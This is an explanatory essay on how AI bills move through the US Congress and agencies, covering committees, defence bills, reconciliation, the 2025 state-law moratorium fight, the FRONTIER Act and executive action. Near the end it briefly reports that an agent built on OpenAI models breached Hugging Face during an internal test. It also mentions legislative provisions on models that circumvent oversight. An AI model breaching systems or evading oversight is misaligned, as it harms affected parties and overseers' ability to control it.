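Introducing a bill guarantees little, as Wagstaff illustrates with one from her time in the Senate. The Consumers LEARN AI Act would have had the Commerce Department run a national campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Senators Kelly, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, introduced it in July 2024, and a House version followed in September. Although the bill had support from both parties and a fairly harmless subject, neither version passed before that Congress ended, when all unfinished bills expire. Sponsors had to introduce it again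 in May 2025, combined with another AI education bill.

After a bill is introduced, it goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on the rules. It goes to every committee with authority over part of it, and one of them takes the lead. In the Senate, a bill almost always goes to one committee, whichever covers its main subject.

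### Why AI bills fall under several committees

Each congressional committee covers certain subjects and agencies. Many agencies use AI or regulate companies that do, so one AI bill can fall under several committees. A House bill that required the government to test advanced models, restricted chip exports and made developers liable for harm could go to the Science, Foreign Affairs, Energy and Commerce, and Judiciary committees. Each would control the part within its jurisdiction.

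If each of the four had an even chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance of all four acting would be about 6%. The real chance is probably higher, because chairs influence one another and House leaders can set deadlines. Chairs also exchange letters in which one lets a bill proceed without giving up any claim to the subject, but somebody has to persuade each chair to send that letter.

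A narrower bill can avoid much of this. Booth, who worked for the Senate Banking Committee, points out that five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine the technology companies that serve banks, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance, can't. A bill to give it that power would affect how lenders use AI without mentioning AI, and it would probably stay with the committees that handle finance.

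Committees also compete for bills. When Congress rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, the Agriculture committees claimed a large role because they oversee the agency that regulates futures contracts, which once mostly covered crops. Members of the Senate Agriculture Committee had received nearly $29 million from the financial sector in the 2008 election cycle, compared with $11 million from agribusiness, so they had good reason to keep their authority. AI gives several committees a similar incentive. A newcomer can spend months persuading one committee's chair and then see another committee claim the bill.

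### What committee chairs control

According to LegiScan, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had received 1,808 bills in that Congress by early November 2026, or about 19 a week. The chair decides which of them get a hearing or a markup, and can kill the rest by not scheduling them.

A hearing lets members question witnesses about a bill or a subject, but a bill can advance without one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell to 15%. The growth shows that Congress is more interested in AI, but it is weak evidence that any bill will advance.

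A bill normally has to pass a committee markup before it reaches the floor. The chair chooses the text and can replace a member's bill with a new draft. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority, so staff do most of the bargaining beforehand. A newcomer who first sees the text at the public markup has probably missed the best chance to change it.

The pseudonymous commenter who criticised Orpheus for never mentioning committees or chairs claimed that nearly everything in Congress apart from elections and constituent calls revolves around committees. They also thought that a fifth of members had more than 80% of the power, and that the least powerful half were the easiest to meet. Those percentages are guesses, but the committee figures support the general point.

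Still, the criticism was a bit harsh, because Orpheus wasn't trying to pass a bill, and an interested office can be worth briefing even if the member isn't on a relevant committee. Orpheus agreed in reply that committees were extremely important for anyone pushing specific legislation, and recommended finding a champion on the right one. Orpheus also said that a bill can't reach the floor without going through committee, which is usually but not always true.

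Party leaders have taken over a good deal of the committee chairs' power, especially over the large legislative packages that contain most of the text Congress enacts.

### Getting through the House and Senate

House majority leaders bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For a more contested bill, they ask the Rules Committee to set the terms of debate and choose which amendments members may offer. The majority party has nine of that committee's 13 seats, so leaders can usually keep an AI amendment they oppose off the floor.

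House members can occasionally get around their leaders with a discharge petition, which can force a vote on a bill that a committee is holding back if 218 members sign it. The ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* notes that some House Republicans used these petitions to bypass Speaker Mike Johnson. The Epstein Files Transparency Act became law in November 2025 after one of these petitions succeeded. But majority-party members who sign are defying their own leaders, and few will do that for a technical AI bill.

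The Senate gives individual members more power than the House does. It can pass a bill by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection prevents that. Senators often warn their party leader privately that they would object, which is known as placing a hold.

Supporters of a bill can try to overcome a hold through cloture, a process for limiting debate. They need signatures from 16 senators, must wait two days of session and then usually need 60 votes. After that, the Senate may debate for up to 30 more hours. Supporters may have to do this twice, first to bring up the bill and then to bring it to a final vote. A majority leader might spend that time on a defence bill, but probably not on a small AI bill, even one that 80 senators support.

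Both chambers must then agree to the same text. Usually, one chamber accepts the other's bill or sends back an amended version, often after private negotiations. Textbooks describe a conference committee, in which members from each chamber write a compromise, but the Congressional Record shows no conference reports for 2025 or the first eight months of 2026.

The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto. The president vetoed two bills in 2025, and Congress had not overridden either veto by the end of August 2026. A credible veto threat can therefore stop a provision much earlier, when negotiators remove it to save the rest of the bill.

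### Entering the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy and authorises military programmes. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members with unrelated proposals try to attach them to it.

The best place for a provision is the base text, the draft that each Armed Services Committee brings to its markup. Members and outside groups send their requests to the committees early in the year. If the chair includes a provision, its opponents need the votes to remove it. Otherwise, a committee member can offer it as an amendment at the markup, where leaders often group uncontroversial amendments into a single vote.

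A provision can also enter the bill on the floor. House members may file more than a thousand amendments to the NDAA, and the Rules Committee chooses which ones get a vote. In the Senate, the bill's managers, usually the chair and senior minority member of the Armed Services Committee, collect agreed amendments into a manager's package. If they seek unanimous consent to add the package, any senator can block it by objecting, so they usually drop a disputed item rather than risk the whole package.

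The final negotiation matters most. The chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, often called the Big Four, work with their staff to settle the differences between the two chambers' versions. They can remove a provision that one chamber passed, rewrite it or add text that neither chamber voted on. Party leaders and the White House also take part in the hardest disputes. Both chambers then vote on the whole package, with almost no chance to change it.

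The NDAA often fails as a way around a hostile committee, though newcomers sometimes treat it as one. When a provision falls outside the Big Four's jurisdiction, they normally ask the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant House and Senate committees to approve it. If a proposal to test commercial AI models belongs to Senate Commerce, for example, the Commerce chair can still block it, and can do so in private without a vote.

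The NDAA also suits proposals about the government's own AI better than rules for private developers, which have less connection to defence and more opponents. Nearly all the AI provisions that Wagstaff lists from recent NDAAs concern the government's own AI, including a pilot programme on aerial refuelling, rewards for finding flaws in military AI, and a team to assess the models that the Defense Department uses. The fiscal 2026 bill had similar provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

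### Money and report language

A law can authorise spending, but the Appropriations committees provide the money separately, usually each year, through 12 subcommittees that each cover a group of agencies. They can give a programme less than its authorised amount, or nothing. They can also fund agencies whose authorisation has expired, so they sometimes have more say over an agency than the committee that is supposed to oversee it.

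The wording of a spending bill can determine whether an agency has to spend the money. According to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the fiscal 2026 spending package set a minimum of $55 million for AI measurement work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It allowed "up to" $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for testing advanced models. NIST would have to spend the $55 million, but it could give the center much less than $10 million.

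Appropriators also write instructions, known as report language, into the reports that accompany their bills. They might tell an agency to study a risk or brief the committee within 90 days. These instructions generally aren't legally binding unless the law itself incorporates them, but agencies usually comply because the same subcommittee will decide their next budget.

Report language can be a realistic first goal for a newcomer. A subcommittee's leaders can add a paragraph without a separate vote in either chamber. The paragraph can't force a private company to do anything, and it may have little effect if political appointees at the relevant agency dislike it. But if it gives the agency a deadline to finish a study, that study can provide some evidence for a later bill.

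### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget legislation by simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that tells particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. Those committees write the provisions, and the Senate limits debate on the resulting bill, so opponents can't filibuster it. The Fulcrum (2025) calculated that senators who voted for the 2025 reconciliation bill represented 44% of the population.

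The Byrd rule limits what the majority can put into such a bill. A senator can object to a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy effect. The rule also excludes changes to Social Security and some provisions that would increase the deficit in later years. The parliamentarian advises on whether a provision breaks the rule, and supporters need 60 votes to keep one that does. If they lose, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill goes ahead.

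A grant of $100 million for NIST to test AI models would probably survive, because its purpose is to spend money. A requirement that companies test their own models probably wouldn't, because the government's cost of enforcing it would be incidental to the regulation. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to solve this problem by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money.

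Wagstaff notes that the reconciliation law passed that year included money for AI in drones, defence audits and research. Reconciliation could therefore plausibly fund AI safety work, but only if the majority party wants it to. Newcomers whose best contacts are in the minority party have little to offer the people writing the bill.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The National AI Initiative Act shows how a civilian AI bill can pass inside the NDAA. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, introduced it in March 2020 with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. The House never voted on it as a separate bill. Instead, the House added the text to its version of the fiscal 2021 NDAA that July, and House and Senate negotiators kept it in the final bill.

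President Trump then vetoed the NDAA. He objected, among other things, that it didn't repeal a law protecting online platforms from lawsuits and that it would rename military bases that honoured Confederates. Neither objection concerned the AI provisions, but those provisions would have failed along with the rest of the bill if Congress hadn't overridden the veto. The Senate completed the override on 1 January 2021.

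The act created a White House office to coordinate AI research and told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also authorised, but didn't appropriate, $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $390 million for NIST. The foundation had spent an estimated $510 million on AI in 2020, so full funding would have nearly doubled its annual AI spending.

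Johnson and Lucas led the committee that might otherwise have objected to losing control of the bill, and that probably helped more than any argument about AI. It also helped that the act mostly funded and organised research. A licensing regime for AI companies would have been much harder to pass, even with the same sponsors.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed as a standalone bill, but only on the second attempt. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, after teenage girls, including one in Cruz's home state of Texas, found that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December. Congressional leaders then added it to a year-end spending package, but the package collapsed when Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

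Cruz reintroduced the bill in January 2025. By then he chaired Senate Commerce, the committee of jurisdiction. In February, the Senate again passed it by unanimous consent. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and House Energy and Commerce approved it in April. Later that month, the House passed it 409 to 2 under suspension of the rules, and the president signed it on 19 May. The law is eight pages long and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

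Civil liberties groups warned that people could misuse the removal process to take down lawful speech. Their objection was reasonable, but they had little chance against a bill backed by identifiable victims, a committee chair, the first lady and companies such as Meta and Snap. Even with that support, the bill died once and took 11 months to become law. A bill on testing frontier models will probably take considerably longer, because its likely victims are hypothetical and some of the companies it would regulate will fight it.

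### Mistakes this path explains

Newcomers often treat a bill's introduction as progress, but the bill number and press release a sponsor gets on the first day don't make a committee markup more likely. It is more useful to ask whether the committee chair wants the bill, whether the other chamber has a version, and which larger bill could include it.

Newcomers may also get involved after staff have settled the text. The NDAA attracts the most attention near the end of the year, when negotiators are finishing it, but requests for new provisions should reach the committees months earlier. By December, an outsider has a better chance of getting a provision removed than added.

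A comprehensive AI bill can be harder to pass than a narrow one because each new subject can bring in another committee and more opponents. Newcomers may still see it as stronger because it covers more risks. Some who do get a programme authorised stop there, and find a year later that appropriators have not funded it.

A senator who places a hold on a bill, or a committee chair who refuses to approve an NDAA provision, doesn't have to explain the decision in public. An advocate who hears no objections may wrongly think the proposal is safe, and may never learn who stopped it.

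Introducing a bill can help even if it never passes on its own, though newcomers who learn how few bills pass may decide it is pointless. Johnson and Lucas introduced the National AI Initiative Act four months before they needed text for the NDAA. It never got its own vote in the House, but they had time to find cosponsors and hear complaints before the deadline. Staff who start drafting only when a must-pass bill is about to move rarely have that time.

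## What do the federal fights of 2025 and 2026 show about how provisions live or die?

In May 2025, House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. They added a few paragraphs to President Trump's tax and spending package, the bill they most wanted to pass. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on 11 May. It barred states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. His committee approved it on party lines three days later, and the House passed the whole package 215 to 214 on 22 May.

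Legislators sometimes vote for a bill without knowing everything in it, which newcomers may not realize. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the package, and that she would have voted against it if she had. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill, although party leaders would probably have bargained with her first. Her admission is unusually good evidence for the practitioners' claim that members have little time to read proposals, which in this case helped the people who had written the provision.

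### The link to broadband money

The moratorium faced a harder test in the Senate, where Republicans were using reconciliation, so it had to survive the Byrd rule. A plain ban on state laws probably would have failed. In June, Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which brings internet service to places that lack it.

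The programme already had about $42 billion, and opponents said Cruz's wording put all of it at risk. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million in new money, and he revised the text after the parliamentarian asked him to clarify this. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still thought the condition applied to more than the new money.

The link to broadband helped Cruz with the Byrd rule but hurt him politically, because Republican senators from rural states had to explain why a provision about AI might affect their constituents' internet service.

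### The compromise and the vote

By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium. Child safety groups, unions and AI safety groups opposed it too. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said he would try to force a vote on removing it.

Both sides had obvious reasons to court Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She had worked for years on children's online safety, and her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

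But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company might have challenged a child safety law by arguing that it was too expensive to follow.

The compromise lasted about a day. On the evening of 30 June, Blackburn said its language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection, and she joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. Early the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as one of a series of setbacks in the technology industry's campaign for a single national standard.

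### Did one legal analysis decide it?

A story popular in the AI safety community gives much of the credit to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Its lawyers supposedly saw that the compromise would not protect children the way Blackburn believed it would, and sent her a quick analysis. She then changed her mind, and the moratorium lost the vote it needed.

The story is plausible, since the flaw in the text was real and Blackburn's stated objection was to the language. Zelizer's experiment with veterans' bills also suggested that legislators may respond strongly to a specific drafting error. But Blackburn's public statement did not mention the analysis, and she was hearing the same warning from several sources. Cantwell said publicly that the compromise did nothing to protect children, and Blackburn received more than a hundred signatures from child safety groups in the same few days.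 Nobody outside her office can say which warning changed her mind, or whether any one of them did.

The story also overstates how decisive Blackburn was. Democrats had 47 Senate seats and needed 51 votes to remove the provision, so they needed four Republicans. Blackburn was only one of the four, and Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already come out against the moratorium. Her reversal probably mattered more for its effect on colleagues, who could hardly claim that the exemptions protected children once the senator who had negotiated them said they didn't.

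Republican leaders had little reason to fight for the provision by then. They passed the package later that day only because Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie, so losing one more senator over state AI laws would have defeated it.

The 99 to 1 result is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal collapsed, because he had nothing to gain from defending a provision that was going to lose. Republican leaders tried to revive preemption within five months, which they probably would not have done if they believed almost the whole Senate opposed it.

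The moratorium fight strongly supports the practitioners' claim that coalitions matter more than arguments. Governors and child safety groups gave Republican senators reasons to oppose the moratorium that did not depend on any view about catastrophic risk. The legal work was still useful, because a precise reading of one phrase could matter a good deal once Blackburn was under pressure to show that the compromise protected children.

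### The fiscal 2026 defence bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Trump endorsed the idea. State officials from both parties objected again, as did prominent Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. The leaders never published an agreed text, and on 2 December Scalise acknowledged that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption. The final version left it out, and Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws a few days later.

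The NDAA was in one way a worse vehicle than the reconciliation package because it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans would have needed Democratic support for an idea they had failed to pass when they needed only a simple majority. The usual advice to attach a proposal to a must-pass bill therefore works mainly for proposals with few opponents.

The Senate's version of the same defence bill contained the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's bill to put American chip buyers first, but negotiators removed it from the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it, with White House support. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. He was attacking Huang, so his figure may be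 too high, but the outcome fits Green-Lowe's account of how organised opponents defeat a proposal that has already won a debate.

Another restriction on China survived in the final law, which limits American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI and other sensitive technologies. Congress had nearly passed similar limits in December 2024, but they were in the same year-end package as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the package collapsed. By 2025, supporters had spent years bargaining over the text, and the White House was not trying to block it. A newcomer who saw only the 2024 failure might have given up a year too early.

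Most of the AI provisions that became law concern the military's own systems. For example, the Defense Department has to write security requirements for the AI it buys and remove DeepSeek and certain other Chinese AI products from its systems.

More surprisingly, Section 1535 requires the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study the likely path of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). It must also propose how the department should adopt such systems and manage their risks, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

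When Orpheus visited Congress in 2023, a newcomer who talked about general intelligence risked sounding like a science fiction writer. Congress has now put the term in a statute. This is only weak evidence against the claim that Washington will not engage with speculative risks, because hardly anyone had a reason to oppose a committee that costs almost nothing and places no duties on AI companies.

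### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to build support for a much larger bill before introducing it. On 4 June 2026, they and two more members from each party published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft included a good deal that the AI safety community wanted. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

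In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still enforce laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

Safety groups were not persuaded. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI safety, had begun running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts earlier that week. Its president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed it because of preemption.

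The draft's bigger problem was in Congress. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected it on the day it came out. The labour federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed its preemption of state laws. Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Guthrie and the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected technology companies to use the preemption clause to challenge a wide range of state laws in court.

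Lieu's explanation matches the advice practitioners usually give. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he told Roll Call, which meant getting groups and members to support the text. Obernolte and Trahan had done some of this by recruiting cosponsors from both parties and publishing a draft so that people could object. But they lacked the support of the chair and the majority leader, and the groups that Democrats normally listen to opposed them. Newcomers may give bipartisan sponsorship too much weight because it is easy to see.

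ARI's campaign is also a counterexample to the idea that safety advocates ignore constituents. ARI advertised to Trahan's voters in her home state about a bill she had not yet published. There is no good way to tell how much the advertisements affected her, because unions, civil liberties groups and colleagues were pressing her on the same point.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. It covers only companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

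The preemption clause was also narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), states could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI and protect minors. This would be little comfort to safety advocates, because state frontier safety laws mostly cover the three areas that would be off limits.

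On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. If the federal law required a safety audit every two years, the July version might prevent a state from requiring one every year. The November version would allow the annual requirement but override a state law that required an audit only every three years.

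The rule would be harder to apply to laws that are stricter in some ways and weaker in others. If a state law gave companies less time to report an incident but covered fewer kinds of incident, a court might have to decide which law protected people more. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how the bill would settle such cases.

The outline strengthened other parts of the bill too. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) says federal officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and the Commerce Department would get an Office of AI Security. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that companies would have to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

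Obernolte, the bill's original sponsor, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. She can introduce her own bill, and would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in January anyway. But a Republican sponsor would help a lot, because the bill will need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

The preemption proposals had changed a great deal in 18 months.

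| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reconciliation bill, House version | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Reconciliation bill, Senate version | Ten-year ban as a condition of certain broadband money | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| 29 June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Five-year ban with exemptions | Collapsed within about a day |
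| November 2025 | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | No agreed text published | Leaders left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year ban on laws about developing models | Sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban on new duties for developers in three areas | Trahan began to rewrite it |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline | Only weaker state laws give way | No full text by the end of November |

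Opponents of preemption therefore got better terms each time they refused an offer, at least on paper. The groups that rejected the June draft would have had a weaker bill if they had followed the advice newcomers often hear, to take a partial win when one is available. They were also lucky with the timing. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) and Mesa's *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (2026) report that Democrats will control both chambers from January. A different election result might have left the same groups with worse terms or no bill.

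Democrats faced a similar choice over energy permits that month. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged colleagues to hold out for a better deal on a permitting bill because their party would soon have more power. HPPR reports that 46 House Democrats voted for it anyway, and the bill went to Trump. On AI, Rebecca Kern of the news service The Capitol Forum thought Democrats might well prefer to wait. But a stronger bill next year could satisfy Democrats and then fail in the Senate. A federal floor also gives technology companies little reason to support the bill, since they would still face rules that vary by state.

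Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits with a federal floor. He also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A newcomer with technical knowledge can find this kind of fault quickly.

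### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defence bill 44 to 12 on 4 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. Safety advocates have long wanted incident reporting for private developers, but Congress again found it easier to start with the government's own systems.

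By July, the bill no longer looked like a safe way to get an AI provision enacted. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed it by only 219 to 206, and that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version because of its cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. None of this had anything to do with AI, and an advocate with a provision in the bill could only wait.

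Supporters of export controls were already using the bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a mid-July move to add three measures on chips and China to the NDAA. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

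A scandal at Nvidia then helped their case. As Lau and colleagues describe it, Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. In the meantime, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers in about six months. Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

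On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the three measures into the final text. Eastland's sources said his was the last approval the measures needed. His committee handles export controls in the Senate, so supporters needed him even though the Speaker and the leader of the opposing party were already in favour. This is the clearest recent example of the power a committee of jurisdiction has over the NDAA.

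Negotiators had not released the final bill by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. Its terms were also uncertain. Eastland describes a ban on selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. The Match Act had become slightly softer. An earlier draft would have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the newer version would let them seek permission to do so.

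The push for the chip bills began months before the scandal broke, and Trump had repeatedly said he didn't want China to buy Blackwell chips, so the White House had less reason to object. The scandal therefore doesn't fully explain the change since 2025, when Nvidia got the GAIN AI Act removed. The supporters' best decision was probably to have complete bills ready before November. Green-Lowe complained that the AI safety movement had nothing comparable in spring 2023, and the chip bills make his complaint more convincing.

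Senators also sought an antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that wanted to slow down together or agree on common safeguards might fear prosecution. The exemption could therefore help safety, but companies might also use a badly drafted one to limit competition.

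Eastland's account of the December negotiations covers only the chip measures, and it was impossible to tell without the final text whether the exemption had survived. The exemption had attracted little public attention before Gold's report, and that lack of attention supports the practitioners' advice to watch the must-pass bills all year.

### The fight over a select panel

The incoming Democratic majority also has to decide who will write its AI bills. Representative Bill Foster's proposal for a select committee would give the House one panel devoted to AI. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported a similar proposal in the Senate on 20 November, as Democrats there debated how to regulate AI quickly.

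Lau and colleagues report that in October Jeffries, whom Democrats have nominated for speaker, declined to rule out a select panel. In November, Semafor reported that the incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he supported the idea.

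The chairs resist a new panel partly out of self-interest, but they also have a reasonable argument. Several committees already employ staff who know the relevant agencies and laws, and a new panel would need months to hire its own. But a single panel might save an AI bill from having to clear several committees.

More than 50 advocacy groups, including ARI and the AI safety group Encode, have focused on the existing committees. In a letter that Bolden describes in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, they asked the two Democratic leaders to choose chairs who support binding rules, oppose preempting stronger state laws and refuse money from technology industry super PACs. The last condition could be awkward for some safety advocates, because Anthropic supports the Public First network. Still, the letter shows that parts of the AI safety community understand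 the point that the pseudonymous critic of Orpheus made about committees and their chairs.

A select committee would not necessarily take much power from those chairs. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi created one on climate change in 2007, the chair of Energy and Commerce objected, and she let the new panel hold hearings and publish reports but not advance legislation. The House's main climate bill went through Energy and Commerce in 2009, passed by seven votes, and never got a vote on the Senate floor.

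## What do newcomers misread about agencies, rules and executive orders?

Newcomers who have watched Congress for a while often turn to the executive branch, because a president can sign an order on AI without waiting for a committee chair or 60 senators. That is reasonable, and some of the most important American AI policy began there. But newcomers tend to mistakenly assume that an agency can act once its officials agree with them, and that a presidential order works like a law.

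### What an agency needs before it can act

An agency can regulate a subject only if Congress has given it the power to. The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict chip exports because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department that authority. The same law would not let the bureau make an American company test a model before releasing it in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release and reports more than 40 completed evaluations. It relies on agreements with developers, though, and can't block a release.

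Some older laws apply to AI without mentioning it. Booth points to the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protect people's financial data. But officials now have less room to stretch such laws. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which was called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court then told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. A newcomer who wants an agency to act should therefore be able to name the section of law that permits the action.

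An agency also needs money and staff. Dean Ball worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 2025, where he was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he says OSTP's budget is so small that many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits. His own job took several months to arrange. He thought OSTP had 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with about 150 under Biden. Even after working there, he told his interviewer, he didn't know "tremendously more" than the interviewer did about what happens inside the leading AI companies.

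The last requirement is clearance, which here means the approval of every agency with a stake in the decision (officials call these stakes "equities"). In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball says the plan was about 75% similar to its final form by late April. He then spent two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it. He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks, and so ran roughly 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. When two agencies wanted conflicting changes, Ball decided between them because he controlled the draft.

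Like a legislative assistant, an official who likes a newcomer's proposal may therefore be unable to promise anything. An agency the newcomer has never visited may raise the objection that stops the proposal. Even after the Action Plan was finished, OSTP had no power to make agencies follow its 90-odd recommendations.

### How a rule is made, and how long it takes

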